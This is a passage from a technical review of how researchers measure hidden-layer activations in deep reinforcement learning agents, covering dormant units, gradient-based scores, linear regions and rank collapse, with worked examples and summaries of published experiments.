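Training on a stored dataset also prevents the states from shifting, because the agent collects no new ones. When Sokar and colleagues trained Q-networks this way, the number of dormant units still rose. It fell when they also replaced the moving training targets with fixed random ones. Changes in the states that agents visit therefore can't fully explain growing dormancy.

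### What an average hides

Take a unit that outputs 2.0 in 1% of states and zero otherwise, and another that outputs 0.02 in every state. The rare unit might detect an emergency, while the constant one does no more than a bias would. Their means are identical:

| | Rare unit | Constant unit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Firing frequency (share of states above zero) | 1% | 100% |
| Standard deviation | 0.20 | 0 |
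| 95th percentile | 0 | 0.02 |
| 99.5th percentile | 2.0 | 0.02 |

The dormancy score can't separate them either, because it uses the mean. Firing frequency can, and so can a high enough quantile, but the 95th percentile is too low and makes the rare unit look dead. The sample also has to be large enough, because in 64 independent states the rare unit has a 53% chance (0.99 to the power 64) of never firing.

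In convolutional layers, each channel's activations can also be averaged over image positions. If a channel on a 20 by 20 grid outputs 4.0 at the position of a ball and zero at the other 399 positions, its mean is 0.01, the same as if it output 0.01 everywhere. The mean also stays the same when the ball moves from left to right, even though the ball's position may determine the action. Recording the maximum over positions, its location and the share of active positions preserves most of the information lost by averaging.

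Averaging over an episode hides timing. A unit that rises steadily from 0 to 1 has the same mean as one that falls steadily from 1 to 0. Mnih and colleagues plotted a network's value estimate over 30 frames of the Atari game Seaquest. An average would not have shown that the estimate jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and fell back once the enemy was gone. For a gripper, it makes sense to report separate means for the approach, the grasp and the lift, and to mark the boundaries by events rather than fixed step numbers, because the grasp may start at step 40 in one episode and at step 90 in another.

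Pooling all time steps also gives long episodes more weight. If ten successful episodes last 50 steps each and one failure runs to a limit of 500, half of the rows come from the failure. Averaging within each episode first, and then across episodes, gives every episode equal weight. Both averages are legitimate, and the choice depends on whether time steps or episodes should count equally.

The network's output has the same problem. Moalla and colleagues found that some failing PPO agents had high average entropy, meaning that their action probabilities were spread out. These agents gave the same probabilities in every state, because all the units in the last hidden layer were dead and the output depended only on the constant bias. An agent whose probabilities changed from state to state could have the same average entropy, so the researchers also needed the variance of the probabilities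 across states, which was zero for the failing agents.

### Successive states are correlated

A pole moves only slightly between time steps, so neighbouring rows of the activation matrix are nearly identical. The autocorrelation at lag k measures this similarity for values k steps apart. To estimate it, one subtracts the mean from the series, multiplies each value by the value k steps later, averages the products and divides by the variance, as *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025) explains for fluid simulations.

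In the simplest model, a first-order autoregressive series, neighbours have correlation r and values k steps apart have correlation rᵏ. If a single value has variance σ², the mean of a long run of N values has a variance of about

(σ²/N)(1 + 2r + 2r² + ⋯) = (σ²/N)(1 + r)/(1 − r)

For independent values it would be σ²/N. The N correlated values are therefore worth only

N_eff = N(1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent ones. At r = 0.95, 1,000 steps are worth 1,000 × 0.05/1.95, or about 26. At r = 0.99 they are worth about 5. An error bar that treats the 1,000 steps as independent is six times too narrow at r = 0.95.

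This formula slightly underestimates how many independent states a short episode is worth. *T-statistic for Autoregressive process* (2018) derives the exact variance, which gives 2.0 independent states for 50 steps at r = 0.95, instead of 1.3.

Real activations may not follow the first-order model, and each unit has its own autocorrelation. The general method is to replace the powers of r with estimated autocorrelations and stop the sum before the estimates become mostly noise. *Lunar regolith effects on low-frequency antennas for Dark Ages 21-cm measurements* (2026), which deals with the same problem in successive measurements along a path on the Moon, adds the autocorrelations in pairs as long as the pair sums stay positive and don't increase. It also warns against the shortcut of dividing N by the lag at which the autocorrelation drops below 1/e. When r is close to 1, this shortcut gives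 about twice the true number of independent samples.

Correlation between successive steps also affects estimates of variance and of the correlation between units. *A few properties of sample variance* (2018) shows that the usual variance estimate is biased for a first-order series. At r = 0.95, the estimate is on average about 4% too low over 1,000 steps and nearly a third too low over 100. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) calculates that the estimated correlation between two independent series, both with r = 0.95, has 19.5 times the variance it would have with independent samples. Two unrelated units recorded for 1,000 steps can therefore appear correlated by chance about as easily as if they had been recorded on only 51 independent states.

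Shuffling the rows of one episode doesn't help, since the mean stays the same. Keeping only every G-th state saves space but adds no information. *The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm* (2015) describes this as a rough alternative to calculating an effective sample size. At r = 0.95, keeping every twentieth state out of 1,000 leaves 50 states, equivalent to about 24 independent ones, compared with 26 for the full recording.

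### Episodes and training seeds

The simplest way to get a reliable error bar is to treat each episode as one data point. The researcher computes the statistic once per episode, takes the standard deviation of those values, and divides it by the square root of the number of episodes. This requires no estimate of r, provided the episodes start independently. With this method, many short recordings are better than one long one, because an episode has only one starting position however long it lasts.

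Even a million episodes from one trained network describe only that network. Another training run, with the same settings but a different random seed, may produce different activations. A claim about a training method therefore needs several seeds. Suppose that a statistic has a standard deviation of 0.10 between seeds and 0.20 between episodes of the same agent. With S seeds and E episodes for each, the standard error of the overall mean is

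√(0.10²/S + 0.20²/(S × E))

Five seeds with 10 episodes each give 0.053. Using 1,000 episodes per seed lowers this only to 0.045, while using 20 seeds with 10 episodes each lowers it to 0.026. Moalla and colleagues ran five seeds per setting, and Todorov and colleagues ran 30 on their grid-world tasks. Five seeds are enough to reveal a large, consistent effect but leave a lot of uncertainty about a modest one.

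### Storage and running statistics

Recording everything gets expensive for image policies. The 2015 Atari network takes an 84 by 84 image stack and has three convolutional layers followed by a layer of 512 units. With the filter sizes and strides that Sokar and colleagues list, its hidden layers output

20 × 20 × 32 + 9 × 9 × 64 + 7 × 7 × 64 + 512 = 21,632 numbers

per state. At 32 bits each, that is about 87 kB per state, or 8.7 GB for 100,000 states. The first layer accounts for 59% of it. The last hidden layer alone needs only 205 MB. Another option is to save the weights and the input images, which take about 28 kB per state at one byte per pixel, and recompute the activations when they are needed.

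If the analysis needs only means and variances, the program can update them as it goes and discard each row. For every unit it keeps a count n, a mean m and a sum of squared deviations S, all starting at zero. When a new activation h arrives, it computes, in this order:

```
n = n + 1
d = h - m
m = m + d / n
S = S + d * (h - m)
```

The variance is S/(n − 1). For the four recorded values of h1 in the worked example, 0.3, 0, 0.1 and 0, the running mean is 0.3, 0.15, 0.133 and then 0.1, and S ends at 0.06, so the variance is 0.02. Computing the variance from plain sums of h and h² means subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers when a unit's mean is much bigger than its spread, and rounding can then make the result badly wrong.

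For the Atari network, m and S together take about 173 kB at 32 bits per value, however many states the program processes. A count of non-zero outputs and a running maximum take little more memory, and keeping separate totals for each phase of the episode preserves the timing. Computing quantiles requires either a histogram for each unit or a random sample of complete rows. The sample is more flexible because it also shows which units are active together.

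The weights must stay fixed while the program accumulates the totals. A running average kept during training mixes activations from many versions of the network, so it doesn't exactly describe any of them. The program should reset the totals at each checkpoint and run the chosen states through the frozen network.

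## How active the units are: means, sparsity and dormancy

The simplest way to summarise a recorded layer is to measure how active its units are. Researchers do this with averages, counts of zeros and the dormancy score, mostly to find out whether a network can still learn.

### Means, variances and zeros

For N recorded states and D units, let H_nj be the activation of unit j in state n. The unit's mean and variance are

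m_j = (1/N) Σₙ H_nj

s_j² = (1/N) Σₙ (H_nj − m_j)²

The running formula given earlier divides by N − 1 instead of N, which hardly matters in a long recording. The layer's mean is the average of all N × D entries. The variance of those entries has two parts:

layer variance = average of the s_j² + variance of the m_j across units

Only the first part depends on the state. Suppose half the units in a layer always output 0 and the other half always output 2. The layer variance is 1, but every state produces the same row of activations, so the layer carries no information about the state. In the two-unit cart-pole policy, both units have a mean of 0.1, so the second part is zero and all of the variance, 0.015, comes from differences between states. The two parts are worth reporting separately.

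The share of zeros, often called sparsity, needs the same care because it can be equal in layers whose units behave differently. It is 50% in the two-unit policy, where each unit is off in half of the states, but it would also be 50% in a layer where half the units never fire and the rest always do. Counting the zeros in each column of H distinguishes the two cases.

*Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a related measure, the fraction of active units, in a software benchmark for studying how agents lose the ability to learn. For a single state, this is the share of units with a positive activation. In a ReLU layer, its average over states equals one minus the share of zeros. The fraction can be lower than the share of units that are not dead, because a dead unit outputs zero in every recorded state. The two-unit policy has a fraction of 50%, but neither unit is dead.

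In tanh layers, the activations worth counting are the saturated ones. The slope of tanh at an output of h is 1 − h², which is 0.19 at h = 0.9 and only 0.02 at h = 0.99, so a researcher might count activations above 0.99 in absolute value. This count should also be per unit. A unit that jumps between −1 and 1 as the pole changes sides is hard to train further, but it still passes the direction of the pole's lean to the next layer, unlike a unit that always outputs 1, which carries no information about the state.

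### The dormancy score

Few units in a large network output exactly zero in every state, but many may output very little. Sokar and colleagues compare each unit's mean absolute activation with the average for its layer:

score of unit i = mean |hᵢ| / ((1/D) Σₖ mean |hₖ|)

A unit is dormant at threshold τ if its score is τ or less. At τ = 0, a dormant ReLU unit is a dead one.

By this formula, the scores in a layer average 1 and sum to D. Sokar and colleagues say they sum to 1, which doesn't match the formula. If they did, the scores in a layer of 512 units would average about 0.002, and a threshold of 0.025 would catch every unit with less than about 13 times the average activity.

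Because the score is relative, one unit can make others look dormant. In this four-unit layer, only unit A changes:

| Unit | Mean activation before | Score before | Mean activation after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1.60 | 30 | 3.85 |
| B | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.077 |
| C | 0.58 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 0.074 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

At a threshold of 0.1, the number of dormant units rises from one to three, although B and C are as active as before. The scores can also miss a drop in activity, since none of them changes if every activation in the layer shrinks to a thousandth of its size. If all the units die, the score is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. Reports should therefore include the raw means with the scores. Rescaling a unit's weights can also change its score without changing the policy.

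Percentages of dormant units are comparable only at the same threshold. Sokar and colleagues used 0 for most of their analysis and 0.025 or 0.1 for choosing units to reset, while other researchers have used values as high as 0.5. If the units' mean activations follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, the share of units at or below a threshold τ is 1 − e^(−τ). That share is 2.5% at 0.025, 10% at 0.1 and 39% at 0.5, so a layer with no dead units could be reported as 39% dormant.

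### Dormant units in Atari agents

Sokar and colleagues developed the score while studying DQN, the method that Mnih and colleagues used to train Q-networks on Atari games. They compared returns on 17 games with five seeds each, but their main dormancy curves cover two games, DemonAttack and Asterix, at a threshold of zero. The share of dormant units rose steadily during training in both games. They found the same trend in other games, in a more data-efficient Q-learning agent, and in the actors and critics of SAC agents that controlled simulated robots.

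The researchers attribute dormancy to training targets that keep changing. A Q-network learns partly from its own estimates of future return, so the target for a given state changes as the network does. To test this explanation outside reinforcement learning, they trained an image classifier on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset. With fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell over 100 passes through the data. When they shuffled the labels every 20 passes, the number rose, with a jump at each shuffle. This fits their experiment on stored game data, in which dormancy fell once they replaced the changing targets with fixed random ones.

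DQN normally updates its weights once every four steps, a replay ratio of 0.25. At higher ratios, which train the network more on the same experience, more units became dormant and returns fell. A learning rate four times smaller reduced the problem but did not remove it. Making the layers two or four times wider left the percentage of dormant units about the same.

To check whether the dormant units mattered, the researchers pruned every unit that became dormant during training. This did not lower the agents' returns. It would have if many of these units had been about to become active again and useful, so the result suggests that dormant units mostly stay dormant.

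It also limits what dormancy can explain about behaviour. If an agent plays equally well without its dormant units, its skill comes from the active ones, and the dormancy count doesn't show what those compute. Adding eight dead units to the two-unit cart-pole policy would make 80% of its layer dormant without changing how the cart moves.

Dormancy is more relevant to plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning. Sokar and colleagues took a DemonAttack agent with many dormant units and trained its network to reproduce the outputs of a better agent's network. Its performance got worse, while a freshly initialised network kept improving on the same task. However, a heavily trained network differs from a fresh one in many ways besides dormancy. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists large weights among the other suspected causes of lost plasticity, and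 cites work in which dead units are an effect of changing data rather than the original cause of that loss.

### Resetting dormant units

Repairing the units is a more direct test. Sokar and colleagues' method, ReDo, computes the scores every 1,000 steps. It gives each dormant unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. At a threshold of zero, the reset doesn't change the network's output, because the unit contributes nothing before or immediately after it. But the unit can now fire, so training can build up its outgoing weights.

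At a replay ratio of 1, DQN with ReDo outperformed plain DQN across the 17 games. It also outperformed DQN with weight decay, which keeps weights small, and DQN with periodic resets of a whole layer. As controls, the researchers reset the same share of units, chosen either at random or for their high scores, and performance collapsed in both cases. This is good evidence that an Atari agent can spare its low-scoring units, and that resetting them helps it learn.

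The benefit of ReDo depends on the network and the task. SAC agents with 256 units per layer gained nothing from it, perhaps because their networks already had spare capacity. With half as many units, SAC agents on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, averaged a return of 4,472 with ReDo and 3,964 without it. The reported uncertainties, 648 and 953, are both larger than the difference.

Park and colleagues tested ReDo on image classifiers whose inputs or labels they repeatedly scrambled. It helped in most conditions, but in some the accuracy still declined. When they scrambled the inputs and used the common optimiser Adam, the best threshold they found was 50. If that threshold is on the scale of the formula above, the scores in each of their 2,000-unit layers sum to 2,000, so at most 39 units per layer could have scored above 50. ReDo would then have reset at least 98% of each layer, and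 its success there would be weak evidence about dormant units in particular.

### When a small activation misleads

A unit can have a small output and still be learning. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, therefore propose a score based on gradients, which measure how much the training loss changes when something in the network changes slightly. Their score, GraMa, has the same form as the dormancy score:

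gradient score of unit i = mean gradient size for unit i / average of that quantity over the layer

The gradient with respect to a unit's output can differ from the gradient that reaches its incoming weights. The dead version of h1, with a bias of −1, receives no gradient at its incoming weights. But a slightly larger output would raise the score for pushing right, so the gradient with respect to the output need not be zero. Liu and colleagues' formula uses the gradient with respect to the output, but their proof that dead ReLU units have a gradient score of zero works only for the gradient after it has passed back through the rectifier. This latter gradient also determines whether the incoming weights can change.

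Even with this reading, the two scores can disagree, because an active unit may receive no gradient. The extra unit h3 = ReLU(v) has outgoing weights of zero, so its gradient score is zero even though its dormancy score classes it as active. The same is true of any unit that ReDo has just reset, until its outgoing weights move away from zero.

In plain ReLU networks, resets guided by either score improved accuracy about equally. Liu and colleagues found this by training an image classifier on CIFAR-100, adding a new class every 15 passes through the data.

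The dormancy and gradient scores diverged in BRO-net, a more elaborate network with shortcut connections and normalisation layers, when it was tested on Dog Walk, a task in which the agent controls a simulated dog. Dormancy-based resets affected many units with large gradients and missed many with small ones. This comparison assumes that the gradient score is the right measure of a unit's ability to learn, so it can't show that the score is better. In a fairer test, removing units with low gradient scores during training reduced returns only slightly, while removing dormant units reduced them more. Across Dog Walk and three similar tasks, gradient-based resets also led to higher returns than dormancy-based resets or no resets, with four seeds per method.

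Liu and colleagues give three reasons why activation size is unreliable in such networks. They tested each reason with a modified SAC agent on Dog Walk, using three seeds.

In a network with shortcut connections, a layer's output may be the sum of two branches, and a recording made after they merge can't separate their contributions. If one branch contributes 2 and the other −2, the recorded value is zero even though both are active. The recorded value can also be well above zero when one branch is inactive, as when the branches contribute 3 and 0.

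Dormancy scores can also mislead because of the choice of nonlinearity. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative pre-activations by a small number, often 0.01, instead of setting them to zero. A pre-activation of −1 then gives an output of −0.01, which looks dormant, but gradients still pass through. Tanh makes the problem worse because its slope is steepest near zero. A unit with tiny outputs is therefore easiest to train, while a unit stuck at 1 gets one of the highest scores in its layer. In SAC agents on Ant with tanh or sigmoid units, resets based on dormancy sometimes gave lower returns than no resets. Resets based on gradients did better, although with tanh the share of units with low gradient scores still rose during training.

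Normalisation layers are the third. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values in each state and divides by their standard deviation, so a unit's output depends on the other units. For example, pre-activations of 1, 1, 1 and 5 become −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, and a rectifier then sets the first three to zero. If the fourth pre-activation changes from 5 to −3, the first three normalised values become 0.58 and those units are active, though their pre-activations are still 1.

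The gradient score is less practical than dormancy for interpreting a finished policy. Both require a set of states and the network's weights, but the gradient score also requires the training loss and the data used to compute it, such as rewards or estimated returns.

### Low dormancy and a falling return

Qiu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, tested the two signals together. They simulated three drones that act as mobile phone masts for 20 people after a disaster. All three drones used the same policy network, with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, and learned with a multi-agent version of PPO. Some agents had no resets. Others had resets of every unit with a dormancy score of 0.5 or less, or only of those that also had small gradients. The researchers ran each version with two seeds, under steady conditions and with conditions that changed eight times:

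| Units reset | Return, steady | Dormant units, steady | Return, changing | Dormant units, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4 | 40–45% | 58.1 | 40–45% |
| Dormant | 50.6 | 10–18% | 39.4 | 15–30% |
| Dormant with small gradients | 78.4 | 10–18% | 72.6 | 10–20% |

The returns are interquartile means, which leave out the top and bottom quarters of the results. Under steady conditions, the agents with the most dormant units had the highest return. The agents with resets based on dormancy alone had few dormant units, but their return dropped abruptly at about 2.5 million steps without a matching rise in dormancy. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the resets had destroyed useful representations while the activation statistics still looked healthy.

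In this case, the policy got much worse while the dormancy count stayed low, because the resets were keeping it low. Once a training method acts on a statistic, that statistic is no longer an independent check on the network. The case doesn't show how often return collapses without a rise in the dormancy count in agents trained without resets.

The dormancy threshold also affects the results. At 0.5, a unit with nearly half the average activity counts as dormant, whereas Sokar and colleagues never went above 0.1 in their main experiments. In Qiu and colleagues' tests under changing conditions, resets based on dormancy alone gave a return of about 28 at a threshold of 1 and about 69 at 0.05, close to the combined method's 72.6. Much of the damage therefore came from resetting too many units, so the results are weaker evidence against ReDo with its usual settings.

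The gradient check made the choice of threshold less important, since the combined method stayed above 64 over the same range. In the first policy layer of the agents without resets, about 45% of units were dormant (at a threshold of 0.5), but only about 17% had small gradients (at a threshold of 0.08). The gap between these figures depends on both thresholds.

The choice of gradient also mattered. Qiu and colleagues used the gradient of the training loss, whereas He and Liu had measured how strongly a unit affects the network's output. When Qiu and colleagues switched to the output gradient, returns ranged from 34 to 81 across four thresholds on one seed. Yuan and colleagues consider how to measure plasticity an open question, and track several statistics at once.

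The drone experiments also show how a statistic depends on the recorded states. The drones share their weights but see different things, and 5–18% of the units in the policy layers counted as dormant on some drones' observations but not on others'.

### On/off patterns

Dormancy summarizes each unit by an average. Another approach is to record which units are on in each state. Cohan (2021), in *Visualizing and Understanding Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, writes this as an activation pattern, a string with a 1 for each ReLU unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off.

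The pattern is useful because a ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches. With two hidden layers, the network computes

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices containing the 1s and 0s of the pattern. If the pattern stays the same, this simplifies to Ax + c, with A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and a constant vector c. All the states with the same pattern therefore share one linear controller. If the output is a motor torque, each entry in A is the change in torque per unit change in an observation. Engineers build some controllers in a similar way by hand, switching between sets of linear rules as conditions change.

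The patterns divide the state space into linear regions. In the two-unit policy, the line a + v = 0 separates two of them. Where a + v > 0, h1 is on and the scores for right and left are (a + v, 0). Where a + v < 0, h2 is on and the scores are (0, −a − v). If both units had a bias of −0.05, a third region would lie between these two, where both units are off and both scores are zero.

A single hidden layer of 64 units has 2⁶⁴ conceivable patterns of active and inactive units, but with two inputs at most 2,081 of them can occur. Each unit's boundary is then a straight line, and D lines divide a plane into at most 1 + D + D(D − 1)/2 pieces. Units in later layers can add more boundaries, and these can bend because the units' inputs have already passed through a rectifier.

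Patterns also reveal units that are on in every recorded state, which activity measures miss. Such a unit may have a high mean and a normal dormancy score, but it acts as a linear unit throughout the recording and, like a dead unit, adds no boundaries between the states.

### Counting regions during training

In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) tested the natural expectation that training divides the frequently visited parts of the state space into smaller regions, giving the agent finer control there. They trained PPO agents on four simulated bodies (HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer), using 18 network shapes with 32 to 192 hidden units in one to four layers, and five seeds for each.

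They joined successive states with straight lines and counted every switch along the way. A point on the line from state s to state s′ is (1 − u)s + us′, with u between 0 and 1. The pre-activation of a first-layer unit changes linearly with u, so it crosses zero at most once, and the crossing point is easy to calculate. Between crossings, the second layer's pre-activations are linear as well, so the program can repeat the calculation layer by layer. The density of regions is then

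density = transitions / (number of hidden units × path length)

The path joining the four states of the cart-pole table in order has three transitions between two regions and a length of 1.21, so its density is 3/(2 × 1.21), or about 1.24. The length depends on the units of the observations, so densities are hard to compare across tasks with different inputs.

For HalfCheetah, the researchers measured every checkpoint along the same path, recorded from the fully trained policy. The number and density of transitions along this path both rose by about 50% during training. Along the paths that the same checkpoints' own policies took, the number of transitions also rose, but the paths became longer, so the density fell. Someone who recorded only the current rollouts would conclude that the regions were becoming coarser, even though the fully trained policy's path was crossing more of them.

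Paths produced by random actions had region densities in the same range as the final policy's path, so training did not strongly concentrate regions where the agent spends its time. Cohan and colleagues conclude that policies develop mainly through fine-tuning, without a large increase in the function's complexity along the final path. Density was roughly the same across network shapes, though deeper networks had slightly more regions per unit.

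Some of these findings held more widely than others. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft instead of repeating a walking cycle, density along the fixed path again rose gradually, but density along the current paths did not fall. With SAC, density started high, dropped quickly and then rose. The researchers suspect that SAC differed because of its different starting weights and its early reward for random behaviour. The regions of PPO's value networks developed much like those of its policy networks, although the two kinds of network serve different purposes.

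A region count also doesn't measure how much the controller changes at each boundary. Adding h3 = ReLU(v) to the two-unit policy creates a second boundary at v = 0 and raises the number of regions from two to four, but the agent acts exactly as before.

Cohan and colleagues found a large difference in trained networks too. They trained networks on recorded actions from PPO agents for HalfCheetah until the imitators earned similar returns. Despite this, the imitators' paths crossed far fewer boundaries, and their region density was lower and did not show the same rise during training. The imitators also started from a different type of random initialization, so the gap may come from initialization as well as the training method.

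## How many dimensions a layer uses: measures of rank

Measures of rank estimate how many separate directions a layer's activations occupy. A layer can have many active units and still occupy few directions. If 64 units always rise and fall together, for example, none of them is dormant, but a single number describes all 64. Researchers usually apply these measures to the last hidden layer, because the network computes its action scores or value estimates directly from it.

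### Singular values and three ways to count them

Each row of the activation matrix H is a point in a space with one axis per unit. For any direction through the origin, we can measure how far along it each point lies and add up the squares of those distances. The first singular direction is the one with the largest sum, and the first singular value, σ₁, is the square root of that sum. Each later singular value is found the same way, using only directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. Strictly speaking, the rank of H is the number of singular values above zero. It can't exceed the number of recorded states, so 64 states can't reveal more than 64 dimensions in a layer of 512 units.

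In the four-state recording of the two-unit cart-pole policy, the squared projections of the activations onto any unit direction add up to 0.1. Both singular values are therefore √0.1, or about 0.316, and the rank is 2. Yet both units depend on one quantity, a + v. The points lie on two perpendicular lines, one where only h1 is on and one where only h2 is on, so they span two dimensions. Rank counts linearly independent directions, so it can exceed the number of quantities that a layer encodes.

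In a large network, small variations keep most singular values slightly above zero, so the strict rank says little. Practical measures ignore weak directions or give them less weight. The effective rank is the smallest k for which

(σ₁ + ⋯ + σₖ) / (σ₁ + ⋯ + σ_D) ≥ 0.99

The approximate rank uses squares instead:

(σ₁² + ⋯ + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + ⋯ + σ_D²) ≥ 0.99

The participation ratio has no threshold and need not be a whole number:

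(σ₁² + ⋯ + σ_D²)² / (σ₁⁴ + ⋯ + σ_D⁴)

It equals D if all the singular values are the same, and 1 if only one is above zero.

These measures can give very different values for the same layer. Take a layer with singular values 100, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 103. The first two sum to 101 and the first three to 102, so it takes three to reach 99% of the total (101.97), and the effective rank is 3. The squares sum to 10,003, and the first accounts for 99.97% of that, so the approximate rank is 1. The participation ratio is 1.0006.

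Some researchers use "effective rank" for a different measure, based on entropy, which gives 1.18 here. Moalla and colleagues tracked five rank measures in their PPO agents and found average correlations between 0.51 and 0.99 during training. The measures tend to rise and fall together, but a rank of 20 by one measure can't be compared with a rank of 20 by another.

### What centring changes

Centring means subtracting each unit's mean from its column before computing the singular values. Without it, the average activation counts as a direction, often the strongest one in a ReLU layer, where no output is negative. Suppose that the value of 100 in the example comes entirely from an offset that is the same in every state. Centring removes it and leaves the other three directions unchanged:

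| Measure | 100, 1, 1, 1 | After centring: 1, 1, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 3 | 3 |
| Approximate rank | 1 | 3 |
| Participation ratio | 1.0006 | 3 |
| Entropy-based rank | 1.18 | 3 |

The raw approximate rank of this layer is 1, although its only strong direction carries no information about the state. Moalla and colleagues describe the approximate rank as the number of dimensions that recover 99% of the variance, but this is exact only for a centred matrix, and their formula uses the raw matrix.

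This function computes the three main measures either way:

```python
def rank_measures(H, share=0.99, centre=False):
    if centre:
        H = H - H.mean(axis=0)
    s = np.linalg.svd(H, compute_uv=False)
    def needed(x):
        return int(np.argmax(np.cumsum(x) >= share * x.sum())) + 1
    ratio = (s**2).sum()**2 / (s**4).sum()
    return needed(s), needed(s**2), ratio
```

None of the three measures depends on the overall size of the activations, so a layer whose only variation is rounding error can have a high rank. A report should therefore include the singular values as well.

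Rank can also change while the policy stays the same. If we multiply h1's incoming weights by 1,000 and divide its outgoing weight by 1,000, the agent acts as before, but the singular values become 316 and 0.316 and the effective rank falls from 2 to 1. Adding the unused unit h3 = ReLU(v) to the original policy raises the effective rank from 2 to 3, also without affecting the cart.

### Falling rank in value networks

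Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the effective rank of value networks drops during training and that returns tend to drop with it. They trained DQN agents on Atari games, SAC agents on simulated robots, and smaller Q-networks on grid mazes. Some agents learned offline, from a fixed dataset, and others collected their own experience.

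In the offline Atari runs, the rank fell steeply after an initial period of learning, often to between 20 and 100 in a layer of 512 units. A dataset four times larger did not prevent the fall. In agents that collected their own experience, more weight updates per step made the rank fall sooner and lowered returns. Sokar and colleagues later found that more updates per step also led to more dormant units and lower returns.

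The researchers suspected bootstrapping, which means training a network towards targets that include its own earlier estimates. Several experiments support this:

- When they trained the network towards returns that the agent had actually received, the rank did not collapse.
- When they kept bootstrapping but restarted the network from fresh weights in every round, it still collapsed.
- It also fell when the network only had to evaluate one fixed policy, so a changing policy isn't necessary.

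The loss of rank also made the layer less useful. In the grid mazes, the team calculated the optimal values exactly and fitted a weighted sum of the layer's activations to them. The error of the best fit grew as the rank fell.

Their mathematical explanation uses simplified networks with no nonlinearity. In these, gradient descent changes large singular values faster than small ones. With three layers of weights, the speed is proportional to the size, so if training pushes equally hard on a singular value of 100 and one of 1, the larger changes 100 times as fast. The gap between strong and weak directions therefore grows. Q-learning repeats this in every round. Once the estimates are close to their final values, each new set of targets contains little that the network doesn't already produce, so nothing restores the weak directions and the loss of rank accumulates. For this last step, they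 replace gradient descent's preference for low rank with an explicit rank penalty, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

They then tried to keep the rank up by adding a penalty to the training loss, proportional to

σ₁² − σ_D²

This shrinks the largest singular value and raises the smallest. In offline training, it improved DQN's return on all 16 Atari games tested, by a median of 74.5%. It improved the return of CQL, a method designed for offline data, on 11 of the 16, by a median of 14.1%. When agents collected their own data, the median return rose by 20.6% for Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, but fell by 11.5% for DQN itself.

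Reducing σ₁ also makes the activations smaller, so the penalty does not isolate the effect of rank. Kumar and colleagues conclude that it treats a symptom rather than the root cause.

### Testing the link more widely

Kumar and colleagues reported a strong association between low rank and low returns but did not claim that low rank by itself causes low returns. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested that causal claim, which they call the rank collapse hypothesis, in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*. They used offline data from bsuite (a set of small diagnostic tasks), Atari and DeepMind Lab (a 3D environment in which the agent needs memory). They also used the 99% effective rank of the last hidden layer, computed from the uncentred matrix.

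On Atari, their narrow comparison covered one algorithm, one batch size and a few learning rates, and networks with higher rank earned higher returns. When they added other models and a larger range of settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some networks with collapsed ranks did as well as the best in the narrow comparison, and some with high ranks did badly. In DeepMind Lab, they found no strong correlation across three versions of a recurrent Q-learning agent, either pooled or separately.

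The broader Atari experiments tested 12 learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.01, and, in separate runs, 128 combinations of changes to the activation function, dataset size, additional losses and other settings. Both sets of runs lasted 20 million weight updates, ten times the usual number for this dataset.

Many of these settings affect rank, and some also affect return directly, which can confound comparisons of rank and return. In one analysis, switching from ReLU to tanh raised final effective rank by about 67, while cutting the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00003 lowered it by about 54. Gulcehre and colleagues also name architecture, batch size, training length and task, as well as quantities that change during training, such as the number of dead units and the size of the weights.

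The activation function also determined how well rank predicted the return. On two games, the researchers split the networks at the median rank and compared the average normalised scores of the two halves. The table gives the advantage of the high-rank half, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Game | ReLU networks | tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 0.089 ± 0.025 | 0.009 ± 0.005 |
| Gravitar | 1.146 ± 0.163 | 0.185 ± 0.118 |

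They call this difference an average treatment effect, but they could not set the rank directly and warn that other factors may explain the difference.

In several experiments, higher rank did not mean better performance. An additional loss called CURL, which trains a network to recognise an image and an altered copy as the same, prevented the rank from collapsing when it had a large weight, but returns got worse. DQN had a much lower rank than behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions by supervised learning, but earned higher returns. The DQN agents also coped better with shifted or rescaled images during testing.

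In another experiment, the team froze one copy of a partly trained agent to generate data and kept training a second copy on that data. When the second copy learned from actual returns instead of bootstrapping from its own estimates, its rank rose, as the earlier results would suggest, but its performance still fell.

### Three phases of learning

Gulcehre and colleagues explain part of this confusion by describing how rank changes over a long offline run. They identify three phases in DQN agents with ReLU units:

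| Phase | Effective rank | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simple behaviours | Falls within a few updates, sometimes to single digits, then starts to rise | Low |
| 2. Complex behaviours | Rises, then usually levels off | High |
| 3. Underfitting | Falls again, often to 1 | Often collapses |

A low rank can therefore occur in a network that has barely begun to learn or in one that has broken down. The number of dead units helps to tell them apart, since there are few in phase 1 and many in phase 3. Dead units also limit the rank, because a layer with d dead units out of D can't have a rank above D − d.

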